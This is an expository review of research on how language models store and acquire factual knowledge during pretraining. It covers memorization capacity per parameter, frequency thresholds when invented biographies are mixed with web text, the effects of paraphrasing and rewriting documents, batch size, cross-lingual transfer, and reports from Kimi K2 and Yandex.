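Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 704 bits, none of which can be predicted. The amount a model memorized grew with the dataset and then leveled off, at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit precision and 3.83 with 32-bit precision.

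Part of the gap probably comes from what each study counts. Every token in a random sequence counts toward the total, but only the names and attribute values in a biography do, although the model may also memorize the wording. The templates and sentence order of a single fixed biography carry about 43 bits, almost as much as the attributes. Models that stored nearly 2 bits of facts per parameter from such biographies would have stored more than 3 bits per parameter in total if they had also memorized the wording.

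The number of exposures mattered in this experiment too. One model's largest dataset had 8 million sequences, and the model was trained on each about 256 times. It memorized little more than half as much of that dataset as of the smaller ones.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, report a result that seems to break the two-bit rule. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts such as (Paris, capital of, France) and searched for the narrowest network that could learn all of them. With up to 40,000 exposures and carefully tuned training settings, the required width grew logarithmically with the number of facts. A width of 19 was enough for 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities. The attention and feed-forward layers of that network have 4,617 parameters.

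These facts contain about 700,000 bits, far more than 4,617 numbers of 32 bits each can hold. Most of the information must be in the embedding table, which has a row of 19 numbers for each entity and makes up 99% of the parameters. When Basareh and colleagues included the table in the parameter count, they found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for all datasets with at least 1,560 facts. They also varied the number of entities while keeping the number of facts at 9,216. A width of 6 was enough for 9,216 entities, but with 96 entities the network needed a width of 45, or about 1.8 bits per parameter.

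In biographies, as in ordinary text, many people's names share tokens, so each person can't have a separate row in the table. The logarithmic growth is therefore a poor predictor of how many people's facts a language model can store.

### Biographies that aren't worth learning

Real training data contain much that a model can't usefully learn. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture in which one eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies and seven eighths from biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people. Most people in that pool never appeared in training, and the rest appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them.

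With junk in the training data, models that saw the useful biographies 100 times stored about 20 times less of them than models trained without junk. After 1,000 exposures, they still stored 1.3 times less than the junk-free models had stored after 100.

The damage depended on the kind of junk. When the junk repeatedly described only 1,000 people, the models learned the useful biographies as well as before. When every useful biography began with a special token, the loss at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and it disappeared at 300 exposures. The researchers compare this token to a web address such as wikipedia.org at the start of a document. Useful and junk biographies otherwise look exactly alike. The model isn't told what the token means, but it can learn that the names after it recur and are worth remembering.

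### Mixing biographies with web text

Unlike this junk, web text contains a great deal that a model can learn. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of various sizes from scratch on a mix of invented biographies and FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web text. The mixing ratio is the share of training tokens that come from the biographies.

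The biographies have five attributes, with five templates for each. Every sentence contains the full name, and each exposure uses a new order and a new choice of templates. In the test, the model completes sentences from the training templates, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". This measures recall in trained wording, not extractability. The facts these models learned may well be extractable too, because text this varied made facts extractable in bioS, but this test can't confirm it.

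A model with 70 million parameters was trained on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people. The accuracies below are averages over three runs, and guessing would give 0.44%.

| Mixing ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

The change was more abrupt in a model with 410 million parameters, whose accuracy stayed near zero up to a ratio of 0.3 and reached 80% at 0.4. The two models aren't directly comparable, because the larger one was trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, so at any given ratio each person appeared a quarter as often. When Gu and colleagues kept the data the same and varied only the model, they also found a threshold in size. Accuracy stayed near zero in small models and rose above 60% soon after the size passed a critical value, which was higher for lower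 mixing ratios. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also had a threshold in mixing ratio, though their training runs were short and covered at most 20,000 people.

To test whether the models had seen the biographies too few times, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long at a ratio of 0.2. Each biography then appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy was still near zero. In the experiments on the course of training, where the data contained only biographies, models learned most attributes after about 32 exposures.

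Limited capacity wasn't the problem either, since the biographies contain roughly 18 million bits and the model could store about 140 million at 2 bits per parameter.

Training time shows the same break. At mixing ratios (r) above 0.4, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to 1/r, as expected if only the number of exposures mattered. At lower ratios it grew much faster. At 0.25, the model needed more than twice as many steps to reach 40% accuracy as an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios had predicted.

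### The knapsack argument

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by treating a fully trained model as something like a knapsack with a capacity of M bits. The overall loss is lowest when the model stores whatever reduces the loss most per bit.

Each additional bit that a model stores about a given fact in the biographies lowers the loss by the same amount. If the fact comes up in a share p of the predictions in the biographies, each bit lowers the loss on the biographies by p. The biographies make up a share r of the mixture, so the overall loss falls by rp, which is the fact's frequency f in the whole training text.

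For the web text, the return diminishes. A model learns the most useful patterns first, and its loss on web text approximately follows a power law,

L(M) = C + A · M^(−α),

where C, A and α are constants. The slope of this curve gives the value of one more bit, αA · M^(−α−1), and web text makes up a share 1 − r of the mixture. Storing the facts is therefore worthwhile only if

f > (1 − r) · αA / M^(α+1).

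When r is small, 1 − r is close to 1, and the threshold frequency is

f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1).

Below the threshold, the model reduces its loss more by using each bit of capacity for web text, even if it could hold all the biographies several times over. Above the threshold, storing facts from the biographies reduces the loss more. These facts are all equally frequent, so they all become worth storing at the same point, and accuracy jumps. A larger model has a lower threshold because it has already learned the more useful patterns in web text, and the remaining patterns reduce the loss less per bit.

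The formula doesn't include the length of training, since f is a frequency per token, not a total. This would explain why 3,000 exposures were useless. A test with different batch sizes also fits the formula. Doubling the batch size doubles how often a fact appears per training step but not per token, and it left the general pattern unchanged.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's junk experiments, by contrast, longer training did help. The junk people appeared too rarely to be worth storing, so the junk slowed learning but was not a better use of the model's capacity.

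Forgetting could also produce a threshold. If training on web text erases what the model learned from one exposure to a fact before the next exposure, no number of exposures will be enough, and the frequency per token again determines whether the model learns the fact. Gu and colleagues mention earlier work that conjectured a threshold for this reason. The capacity argument has the advantage of predicting how the threshold should change with model size.

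### The predicted and the measured exponent

To measure the threshold, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 invented people into 100 groups, some of which appeared much more often than others, and mixed the biographies with web text at a ratio of 0.01. For each model, they took the threshold to be the frequency of the most common group with an accuracy below 80%.

The thresholds fell along a straight line when plotted against model size on logarithmic scales, with an exponent of 1.152. The theory predicts an exponent of 1.283, based on a separate measurement in which the loss on web text fell with model size with an exponent of α ≈ 0.283. The two threshold exponents are close, and both are above 1, as the theory requires.

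With the measured exponent, a model with ten times as many parameters can learn facts about 14 times rarer (10^1.152), and a fact that appears half as often needs a model about 1.8 times as large. With the predicted exponent, the tenfold larger model could learn facts about 19 times rarer.

Testing a dataset on a small model before using it to train a large one can therefore mislead developers. If the facts are below the small model's threshold, the dataset will look useless, although the large model might learn nearly all of it. Specialized sources usually make up a small part of the training text. For example, Wikipedia accounts for less than 0.1% of the tokens in the data for OLMo 2.

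### Real facts in existing models

Researchers can't control how often a fact appears in ordinary training text, so they have to estimate it. Gu and colleagues used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts from Wikidata, and estimated how common each fact is from the monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia page. For each model, they found the number of monthly views above which it answered at least 60% of the questions correctly. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this threshold generally fell as a power of model size, with a different exponent in each family.

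Unlike the biography test, PopQA measures whether a model can give a fact when asked, because it consists of questions, posed with 15 worked examples in the prompt. But page views are only a rough substitute for frequency in the training data. The relationship is also too loose to support precise conclusions about a single model. A fit over 30 models gave an estimate of 514 billion parameters for GPT-4, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

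In two other studies of real facts, larger models also recalled rarer facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Newer models were not significantly more accurate than older ones of the same size, although models of a given size have improved quickly at reasoning.

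Li also studied mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their total number of parameters predicted their knowledge better than the number used per token. Allen-Zhu and Li had found the same in the biography experiments, where a model with 32 experts in each layer used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter.

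Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Across 16 models, reference quality rose gradually with both model size and the number of publications on the topic, following an S-shaped curve.

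A gradual rise is consistent with the sharp thresholds in the biography experiments. Every fact in those experiments was equally common, so all of them crossed the threshold together. Real facts vary enormously in frequency, so they cross it a few at a time as models grow. However, both studies are observational, and larger models often differ from smaller ones in training as well as size. Smith and colleagues say that only controlled pretraining could establish that frequency causes the difference.

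### Making each fact more frequent

If learning depends on how often each fact appears per training token, a developer can help a model learn by giving it fewer facts. Gu and colleagues tested this with the 410-million-parameter model and a mixing ratio of 0.2. They removed the biographies of some of the 1.28 million people and repeated the rest more often, so biographies still made up the same share of the training text.

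| People kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

The scores appear to count everyone in the original dataset, including the people who were left out. If so, the model trained on 320,000 people knew about 94% of those people's attributes. The most striking difference is between the model trained on 800,000 people, which saw each person about 80 times and knew almost nothing, and the model trained on 720,000, which saw each person about 89 times and knew about 70% of what it was shown.

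These runs also allow a rough check on the exponent. At a mixing ratio of 0.2, the 410-million-parameter model began to learn when each person appeared about once in 360 to 400 million tokens, and the 70-million-parameter model when each person appeared about once in 107 to 128 million. The larger model's threshold frequency was therefore around three times lower, whereas an exponent of 1.152 implies nearly eight times. An exact match was unlikely, because the comparison uses the point where learning starts instead of 80% accuracy, and the mixing ratios were much higher than in the main measurement. Still, the exponent may not hold equally well in every setting.

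Raising the mixing ratio to 0.3 without removing anyone gave worse results on both the biographies and general tests. The model still learned almost none of the biographies, and its average score on five general tests fell by 2.1 percentage points compared with training on web text alone. The drop was 1.1 points with 720,000 people and a ratio of 0.2.

The second remedy keeps all the facts but states them in fewer words. Gu and colleagues tested it on their WikiBio dataset, which contains the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 Wikipedia biographies, each with ten paraphrases by a Llama model. They added short entries, each consisting of a label and the person's name, birth date and occupation, and reduced the number of passes over the dataset to keep the mixing ratio at 0.1. Because the entries are so short, adding entries equal to 10% of the original text roughly doubled the frequency of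 each fact, and adding 30% roughly tripled it.

They then continued training an existing 410-million-parameter model on this mixture and tested it with prompts such as "The painter [name] was born on", accepting any answer with the right year and month. With 10% of short entries, the model learned about 4 times as many birth dates as without them, and with 30% about 20 times as many. Removing half the people gave a fourfold gain. Tripling the frequency of a fact can thus have a far more than proportional effect, as one would expect near a threshold. The short entries barely reduced general ability any further. The average score on the five tests was 55.8% with 30% of short entries and 56.0% without any.

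## Invented facts inserted into the training of larger models

The mixing experiments mostly tested whether a model could complete sentences in wording it had been trained on, so they don't show whether the main lesson of bioS, that varied text makes facts extractable, still holds when ordinary web text surrounds the facts. Several groups have investigated this by adding new documents to the training data of models with up to 32 billion parameters. The first results seemed to contradict the biography experiments, partly because the researchers tested something different.

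### Ten exposures in OLMo

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They started from checkpoints saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of training. OLMo's developers had released its checkpoints and the exact order of its training data.

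GPT-4 wrote 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars under Prime Minister Zorgon, using Wikipedia descriptions as templates. The researchers added these passages to OLMo's usual training data. They inserted 40 passages once, 40 ten times in identical form, and 40 ten times with different wording each time. Repeat insertions were 100 training steps apart, and each batch had 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

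The test for each passage was 15 unfinished sentences. Five came word for word from the passage. The other ten used new wording; five of these were rewordings that ended in the same phrase, and five required the model to combine information from different sentences. None were questions, and the researchers measured the log probability of the missing words instead of having the model produce an answer.

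Each exposure raised the probability of the missing words, but part of the gain faded before the next exposure. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller one. Later checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones, so additional pretraining had not made the model learn new facts faster.

Forgetting followed a regular curve. If R(t) is the share of the total gain that remains t steps after its peak, then

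R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log₁₀(t₂/t₁).

For exact sentences from repeated passages, a was 0.25 in the 7-billion-parameter model at the middle checkpoint, so each tenfold increase in the time since the peak removed a quarter of the original gain. Chang and colleagues extended the line and estimated that the gain would disappear after about 105 billion tokens. If a fact recurs less often than this, its gains could never build up, which is how forgetting would explain the thresholds in the mixing experiments. The estimate is rough, because the measurements covered less than 7 billion tokens after the last exposure. With batches of 128 sequences, each exposure had a larger effect, but the estimated time to complete forgetting fell to about 3 billion tokens.

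Identical copies raised the probability more than paraphrases did for all three kinds of sentence. One would expect the opposite from bioS, at least for the reworded sentences, because varied biographies raised extraction accuracy there from 9.7% to 96.6%. The gains from identical copies also faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two groups of passages were about level. The difference in fading was not consistent, however. For reworded sentences at the middle checkpoint, the fading rate a was 0.25 with identical copies and 0.23 with paraphrases in the larger model, but 0.22 and 0.26 in the smaller one.

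This finding is weaker evidence against the bioS results than it seems. GPT-4 wrote the original passages under instructions to begin and end every sentence with a named entity and to avoid pronouns. The originals therefore resemble the bioS biographies that repeat the person's full name, and that repetition improved extraction even without varied text.

The paraphrases also omitted some of the words in the test. GPT-4 was told to write them "clearly and concisely", and the sample in the paper lacks four of the five phrases tested with the exact and reworded sentences, including "Zorgon's leadership" and "Mars' inhabitants". If that sample is typical, these phrases appeared far less often in the paraphrased passages than in the identical copies.

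The reworded sentences keep much of the original context, so a model could still complete many of them by relying on the surrounding facts. A question about Marisol Dean Hartwick, by contrast, gives the model only her name.

Chang and colleagues did not study how these probabilities relate to the answers a model generates. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) linked the two for four invented texts. During the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, an algorithm checked the probability the model assigned to the facts and adjusted how many paraphrases to insert over the next 1,000 steps to reach a target. The researchers chose this target from preliminary runs that compared such probabilities with the model's ability to answer questions. The final model acquired the facts.

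### Paraphrases, explanations and batch size

In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), Lee, Huang and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried to explain the conflict over paraphrases. They used real documents rather than biographies or invented facts. The 36 documents were 12 computer science papers, 12 opinions from US federal appeals courts and 12 medical case reports, all of which appeared after the cutoff date of OLMo 2's training data. A search of that data for their titles and sample sentences found no matches.

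Language models rewrote the documents as paraphrases and explanations. The paraphrases followed each document paragraph by paragraph and kept its headings and technical terms. The explanations, which Lee and colleagues call auxiliary views, presented the same material as textbook chapters, blog posts, and Stack Exchange-style questions and answers.

The researchers then trained OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters for 100 steps. Every batch mixed text about the documents with general web text. They compared training on the original documents alone, on the originals in rotation with nine paraphrases, on the same rotation with explanations added, and on the explanations alone.

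Adding explanations also adds text, which could help by itself. The researchers therefore repeated the originals and paraphrases more often in the other versions, so that every version had the same number of tokens about the documents. In the main runs this was about 41 million tokens, nearly 40% of all the training text. Reaching that total with the originals alone took roughly 195 passes over each document.

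The test had 6,435 factual statements, each based on one sentence from a document but reworded to make sense on its own, with the answer at the end. Another 430 statements required an inference that the document did not spell out. Most statements also had a multiple-choice version. The study therefore tests new wording and new questions, although a multiple-choice question lets the model pick an answer without producing it.

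The table shows results from a run that continued pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model with its original data and settings, in batches of 1,024 sequences. Log probabilities closer to zero are better.

| Text about the documents | Factual statements, log probability | Factual questions, accuracy | Inference statements, log probability | Inference questions, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% | −14.79 | 41.3% |
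| Originals | −10.00 | 37.2% | −12.85 | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | −12.53 | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and explanations | −9.56 | 40.3% | −10.82 | 49.2% |
| Explanations | −11.99 | 42.3% | −10.62 | 50.9% |

The training texts rank differently on the two kinds of test. Training on the originals made the missing words in factual statements about 500 times more probable but raised accuracy on factual questions by only three percentage points. Training on explanations alone gave the smallest improvement on the factual statements and the largest on the questions. A study that measured only the probability of missing words, as Chang and colleagues' did, could not have found this difference. Even the best model got most of the factual questions wrong.

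Explanations helped the 1-billion-parameter model little, the 7-billion-parameter model more, and larger models more still. Adding explanations to paraphrases also raised accuracy in five other base models, by 1.2 to 3.3 points on factual questions and 0.3 to 5.9 points on inference questions.

Lee and colleagues checked whether the explanations contained the answers. Only 33% of the correct phrases for the factual statements appeared in the explanations, compared with 60% in a set of 49 paraphrases and 70% in the originals.

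Heavy repetition might also have lowered the scores for the originals and paraphrases. When the researchers removed the extra repetition, explanations alone still did best, with 39.9% on factual questions and 46.5% on inference questions. Adding explanations to paraphrases now barely helped on factual questions, raising the score from 38.9% to 39.2%.

Practice with questions, which mattered so much for the invented capitals, doesn't explain the result. Models trained on only one genre of explanation scored 39.8% on factual questions when that genre was questions and answers, 39.4% when it was textbook chapters and 38.8% when it was blog posts. The amount of different text doesn't explain the result either, because the explanations total about 1.6 million tokens before repetition, while the originals and nine paraphrases total about 2.2 million.

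The order of the facts may be part of the reason. The paraphrases changed the wording but kept the order of the paragraphs, much like the bioS biographies with five wordings in a fixed order. A textbook chapter or blog post can rearrange the facts. In bioS, changing the order helped more than changing the wording. Lee and colleagues did not test this, but it would be easy to test by shuffling the paragraphs of the originals.

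The explanations didn't have to come from a strong model. Across eleven combinations of models and settings used to write them, factual accuracy was between 38.5% and 40.5%, compared with 37.7% for paraphrases. Explanations by gpt-oss-20B, which knew the least about the subjects beforehand, gave the highest accuracy. This supports Allen-Zhu and Li's argument that a small model can rewrite documents for a larger one.

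In their batch-size experiments, Lee and colleagues used six documents, either alone or with paraphrases. With batches of 64 sequences, the 7-billion-parameter model got better at inference statements for about 20 exposures to the originals alone, then leveled off and became much worse. With paraphrases added, it kept improving until about 40 exposures. With batches of 256, the model did almost as well on the originals alone as it did with paraphrases, where its results had hardly changed.

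Results on factual statements followed a different pattern. Paraphrases helped models with at least 7 billion parameters when batches were small. Larger batches barely improved results with the originals, but they still reduced the advantage of paraphrases. With batches of 256 sequences, the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters did better with the originals alone. With batches of 1,024, neither the originals alone nor the paraphrases were consistently better, as the table shows.

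Lee and colleagues think larger batches prevent overfitting because they contain more general text, which makes paraphrases redundant. They argue that this reconciles the earlier studies, since Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences, while Chang and colleagues used 2,048.

The explanation fits Chang and colleagues' result, but so does the simpler one that they repeated their passages too few times to do harm. The passages appeared only ten times, and in the Pennsylvania experiments repetition became harmful only after about 20 exposures.

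The batch-size explanation fits bioS less well. The bioS batches contained only biographies, so larger ones would have added more biographies and no general text. A larger batch also would not stop the model from using a person's birth date to retrieve their birth city. An existing experiment with biographies and large batches is a better test.

### Biographies in Hubble

*HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each model had two versions, one trained on web text alone and one trained on web text with other documents inserted. The inserted documents included book passages, test questions and biographies of invented people, and made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one.

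A program wrote the biographies from a template that gives a person's nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and identification code. The template repeats the person's first name in every sentence. The program chose names, birthplaces and universities to suit the nationality, using statistics from a database of real people, so a model can guess some facts from others. The researchers randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. The biographies that never appeared show how well a model can guess facts it hasn't seen.

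The researchers tested recall by asking the model to finish a sentence or choose among possible endings, with varying amounts of the biography as context. The fullest prompt includes everything before the missing fact, a shorter one only the name and nationality, and the shortest only the name, as in "Dora Sloan is an alumni of". The name-only prompt is very close to the quick test suggested earlier for bioS. All the prompts use the template's wording, and none is a question.

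With the fullest prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens recalled nearly all the facts after only 16 copies, or one exposure in about 6 billion tokens. The small models in the mixing experiments could learn only facts that appeared much more often. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the name. For example, the models could generate identification codes after the rest of the biography, but they continued with a generic statement when they had only the name. Facts that came later in the biography were generally harder to recall from the name and nationality, except for email addresses and identification codes.

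The name-only failures resemble those in bioS, but they don't show that the link to the name is missing. The model may also have produced a generic continuation because it didn't recognize the prompt as a request for that fact.

For the most relevant comparison, Wei and colleagues trained two more models on 100 billion tokens each, with a different paraphrase for every exposure, so a person with 256 exposures had 256 differently worded biographies. A program checked that each paraphrase contained every fact. Chang and colleagues seem not to have checked their paraphrases this way.

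When the 8-billion-parameter model had to choose the missing fact with the rest of the biography in view, its accuracy was 100% after training on identical copies and 89% after training on paraphrases. Given only the name, it did better after training on paraphrases, at least for people with many exposures. Both results are what the bioS experiments would predict. The name-only prompts are a stricter test for the model trained on paraphrases, because it did not train on the template.

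These models used batches of 1,024 sequences, so large batches do not always make paraphrases redundant. A test that supplies most of the surrounding text can miss the main benefit of varied wording. Model size also matters, since the 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases could not generate the facts. Much smaller bioS models could, but they trained on nothing else and saw each person hundreds of times.

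The results don't show that the models could answer ordinary questions about these people. In a separate test, Wei and colleagues inserted paraphrases of questions from MMLU, and both models then scored no better than chance on the original questions. This is weak evidence about how facts transfer, because even the 8-billion-parameter model had barely learned to answer such questions. It scored 28% after training on 100 billion tokens without the insertions, compared with 25% for guessing.

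With the same number of copies of the invented facts, models trained on 500 billion tokens recalled less than models trained on 100 billion, because the copies were spread more thinly. This agrees with the mixing experiments, where a fact's frequency per token mattered more than its total number of exposures.

To study timing, the researchers trained six models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and inserted the documents during only one half or one quarter of each model's training. The model given the documents only in the first quarter did not recall them at the end of training, while the one given them only in the last quarter recalled more than a model trained on them throughout.

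Chang and colleagues' curves predict a similar result. For a model of this size, they imply that the gain from identical copies disappears after about 40 billion tokens, and this model was trained on another 75 billion after the first quarter of training. But the test measures only recall, so some of the facts the model could no longer recall may still have been stored, as in the earlier experiments on forgetting.

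### Facts learned in another language

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and had each one restated in many short documents. They inserted the documents into the pretraining data of models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters, then tested the models on multiple-choice questions that had never appeared in training.

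In models trained on one language, accuracy was near chance for facts absent from the training data and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. The absent facts serve as a control for the kind of guessing that made Kirchenbauer and colleagues' multiple-choice results hard to interpret. Ordinary pretraining on varied documents can therefore enable a model to answer a new question about a fact without fine-tuning on questions about other facts, although this test only required the model to choose among given answers.

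The main experiments used two languages in equal amounts, either English and Arabic or English and Russian. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in every combination. The researchers then fitted the equation

accuracy = α + β_same · N_same + β_other · N_other,

where N_same is the number of exposures in the language of the question and N_other is the number in the other language. The ratio β_other / β_same gives the value of a foreign exposure compared with a native one. Because accuracy does not actually rise in a straight line, the ratio is only an approximation.

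| Languages and model size | Value of a foreign exposure |
|---|---|
| English and Arabic, 360 million parameters | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic, 7 billion parameters | 5.9% |
| English and Russian, 360 million parameters | 1.9% |

An exposure in the other language therefore barely helped the model answer the question. To find out why, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers. To the model, "Durham" in one copy was as unrelated to "Durham" in the other as two different words would be. The value of an exposure in the other copy was about zero at both model sizes, so the failure can occur without differences in grammar or culture.

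Sharing part of each token's embedding restored the transfer. When matching tokens shared 20% of their embeddings, an exposure in the other copy was equivalent to 8.6% of a native one, and this rose to 82.7% when they shared 50%.

In the tests with real languages, the researchers replaced each Arabic word with an English counterpart but kept Arabic word order and grammar. This raised the value of a foreign exposure from 0.9% to 12.6% in the small model and from 5.9% to 12.5% in the large one. For Russian, the value rose from 1.9% to 23.3%. Shuffling the dictionary so that it mapped Arabic words to unrelated English words reduced the value for Arabic to 3.0%.

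French translations did help in bioS, but they left most names unchanged, so the tokens that identified the person were the same in both languages. Arabic and Russian write names in other scripts. Even in the word-by-word translations from Arabic, words missing from the dictionary were spelled out letter by letter in the Latin alphabet, so an invented name like Cultramive would probably be spelled differently from the English original. This may partly explain why most of the gap remained.

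## Real documents and models trained on the web

Models trained on real documents also recite text that they cannot answer questions about. The gap is usually smaller than in bioS, and rewriting the documents narrows it less. The improvement depends heavily on how much rewritten text each fact gets.

### Llama 2 and the films of 2023

In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 further on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles from the site's "2023" category. Most of the facts were too recent to be in the model's original training data. A language model generated roughly five questions per article, such as who edited the film *Oppenheimer*.

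The main test used 256 articles about films, and another 1,720 film articles with their own questions served as practice material. As in bioS, the model trained on the test articles but not on the questions about them. The 7-billion-parameter model trained for ten passes over the articles and the 70-billion-parameter model for five. With enough training, perplexity on the articles fell to one, its lowest possible value, so the model predicted nearly every token with certainty.

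| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Test articles | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then the practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| All articles and practice questions together | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Practice articles and questions together, then the test articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

The last row is a fairer ceiling than 100%, because the scoring accepts only exact matches and some of the answers are long. Relative to that ceiling, the smaller model could produce less than half of what it had memorized when it was trained on the questions last. Forgetting was not the cause, because accuracy was 30.2% even when Jiang and colleagues kept the test articles in the data during the question stage.

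This study confirms only some of Allen-Zhu and Li's results, though their footnote in *Physics of Language Models* cites it as confirming that the results also apply to a pretrained Llama 7B model. It does confirm that a model can fit a text almost perfectly and still fail most questions about it, and that mixing questions with documents works better than adding them afterward. But Jiang and colleagues point out that training on questions after the documents helped their models a little, by 2.7 and 4.7 percentage points, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li had found it ineffective. They also did not rewrite the articles, so their study doesn't test whether varied text would help models answer the questions.

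They suggest that Llama 2 did better than the bioS models because its original training data contained both documents and questions, from which it had already learned something about retrieving facts. A test on bioS supports this explanation. Before any training on the biographies, Llama 2 7B correctly answered 2.9% of the questions about the invented people, about the rate expected from guessing. After training on the biographies, it answered 29.6% correctly, compared with 9.7% for the original model trained on single biographies. A version trained first on articles and questions about events of 2023, and then on the biographies, reached 58.1%.

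The order of the practice material also mattered. In one experiment, the model trained on each practice article three times and then on its questions three times before moving on to the test articles. It scored 27.2%, no better than with no practice. When the questions came before each article, it scored 38.2%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a model should learn how people will ask for facts before it learns the facts, much as Jang and colleagues later found with request forms. The order mattered less when the model cycled through all the practice material three times (45.9% with questions first and 43.2% with articles first), probably because the model had already seen each article's questions by the second cycle.

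### Rewriting in production models

Companies that train large models have since adopted the advice to rewrite documents, and two of them have published comparisons.

*Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on a model with about a trillion parameters, compares three ways of training an early version of the model on Wikipedia text. The company then tested the model on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. Accuracy was 23.8% after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over a single rewritten version, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten rewritten versions.

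All three runs contain ten exposures to each fact, so the comparison resembles the one between single and multiple biographies in bioS. But about 70% of the improvement came with the single rewrite, which the model was trained on ten times in identical form, so variety across rewrites can't explain that part. The rewriting model may have stated the facts more explicitly, for example by using names where the original had pronouns, or its text may have been easier to learn for other reasons. Variety accounts for at most the remaining 1.5 points, a difference that could partly be chance. In the full training run, Moonshot rewrote each collection of documents no more than twice.

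The Russian company Yandex gives a fuller account in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026), a report on a model with 80 billion parameters. Its developers cite *Physics of Language Models* as their reason for trying augmentation. They chose encyclopedia pages known to contain the answers to an internal test, then briefly continued training an existing model on different versions of those pages. Because every run used the same source pages, the comparison separates the effect of rewriting from the effect of finding better documents.

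| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 59.5% |
| Questions and answers | 59.6% |
| Rewrites | 61.8% |
| Originals and questions | 62.7% |
| Originals and rewrites | 64.1% |
| Originals, rewrites and questions | 66.4% |

The rewrites included a passage about the founding of Saint Petersburg retold by a riverboat tour guide and again in the style of a medieval chronicle. The rewrites worked better alongside the originals than alone, perhaps because a rewrite can leave facts out. Yandex also tried other kinds of augmentation, but several that had helped in small tests gave no statistically significant gains at a larger scale or when combined with others.

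The gains also failed to carry over to long training runs. Yandex added the rewritten pages to a much larger collection of documents and trained for longer, but scores on factual questions did not rise as expected, and some were lower than after the short runs. The developers think that each useful fact had become too rare relative to everything else in the mixture. More passes over the data did not solve the problem. Gu and colleagues' experiments with biographies and web text would predict both results, since the models in those experiments learned a fact only if it reached a certain frequency per token. The explanation remains untested here, though, because the short and long runs differed in other ways. The short runs continued from a model already trained on trillions of tokens, while the long ones started from random parameters.

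Yandex then rewrote a much wider range of pages, about 30% of the web documents it had selected for their factual content. In a short run, this raised accuracy on HardMultiQA, a difficult test based on what users ask, by about 3 percentage points. When the developers trained models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, the new data as a whole raised accuracy from 51.2% to 56.1%, though better document collection probably contributed substantially to that gain. When they searched for web pages that would help with their test questions, they found that 41% had never entered the collection and that filters had removed another 24%. Web-trained models may therefore give many wrong answers because the relevant pages were missing from their training data, rather than because they failed to store or retrieve the facts.

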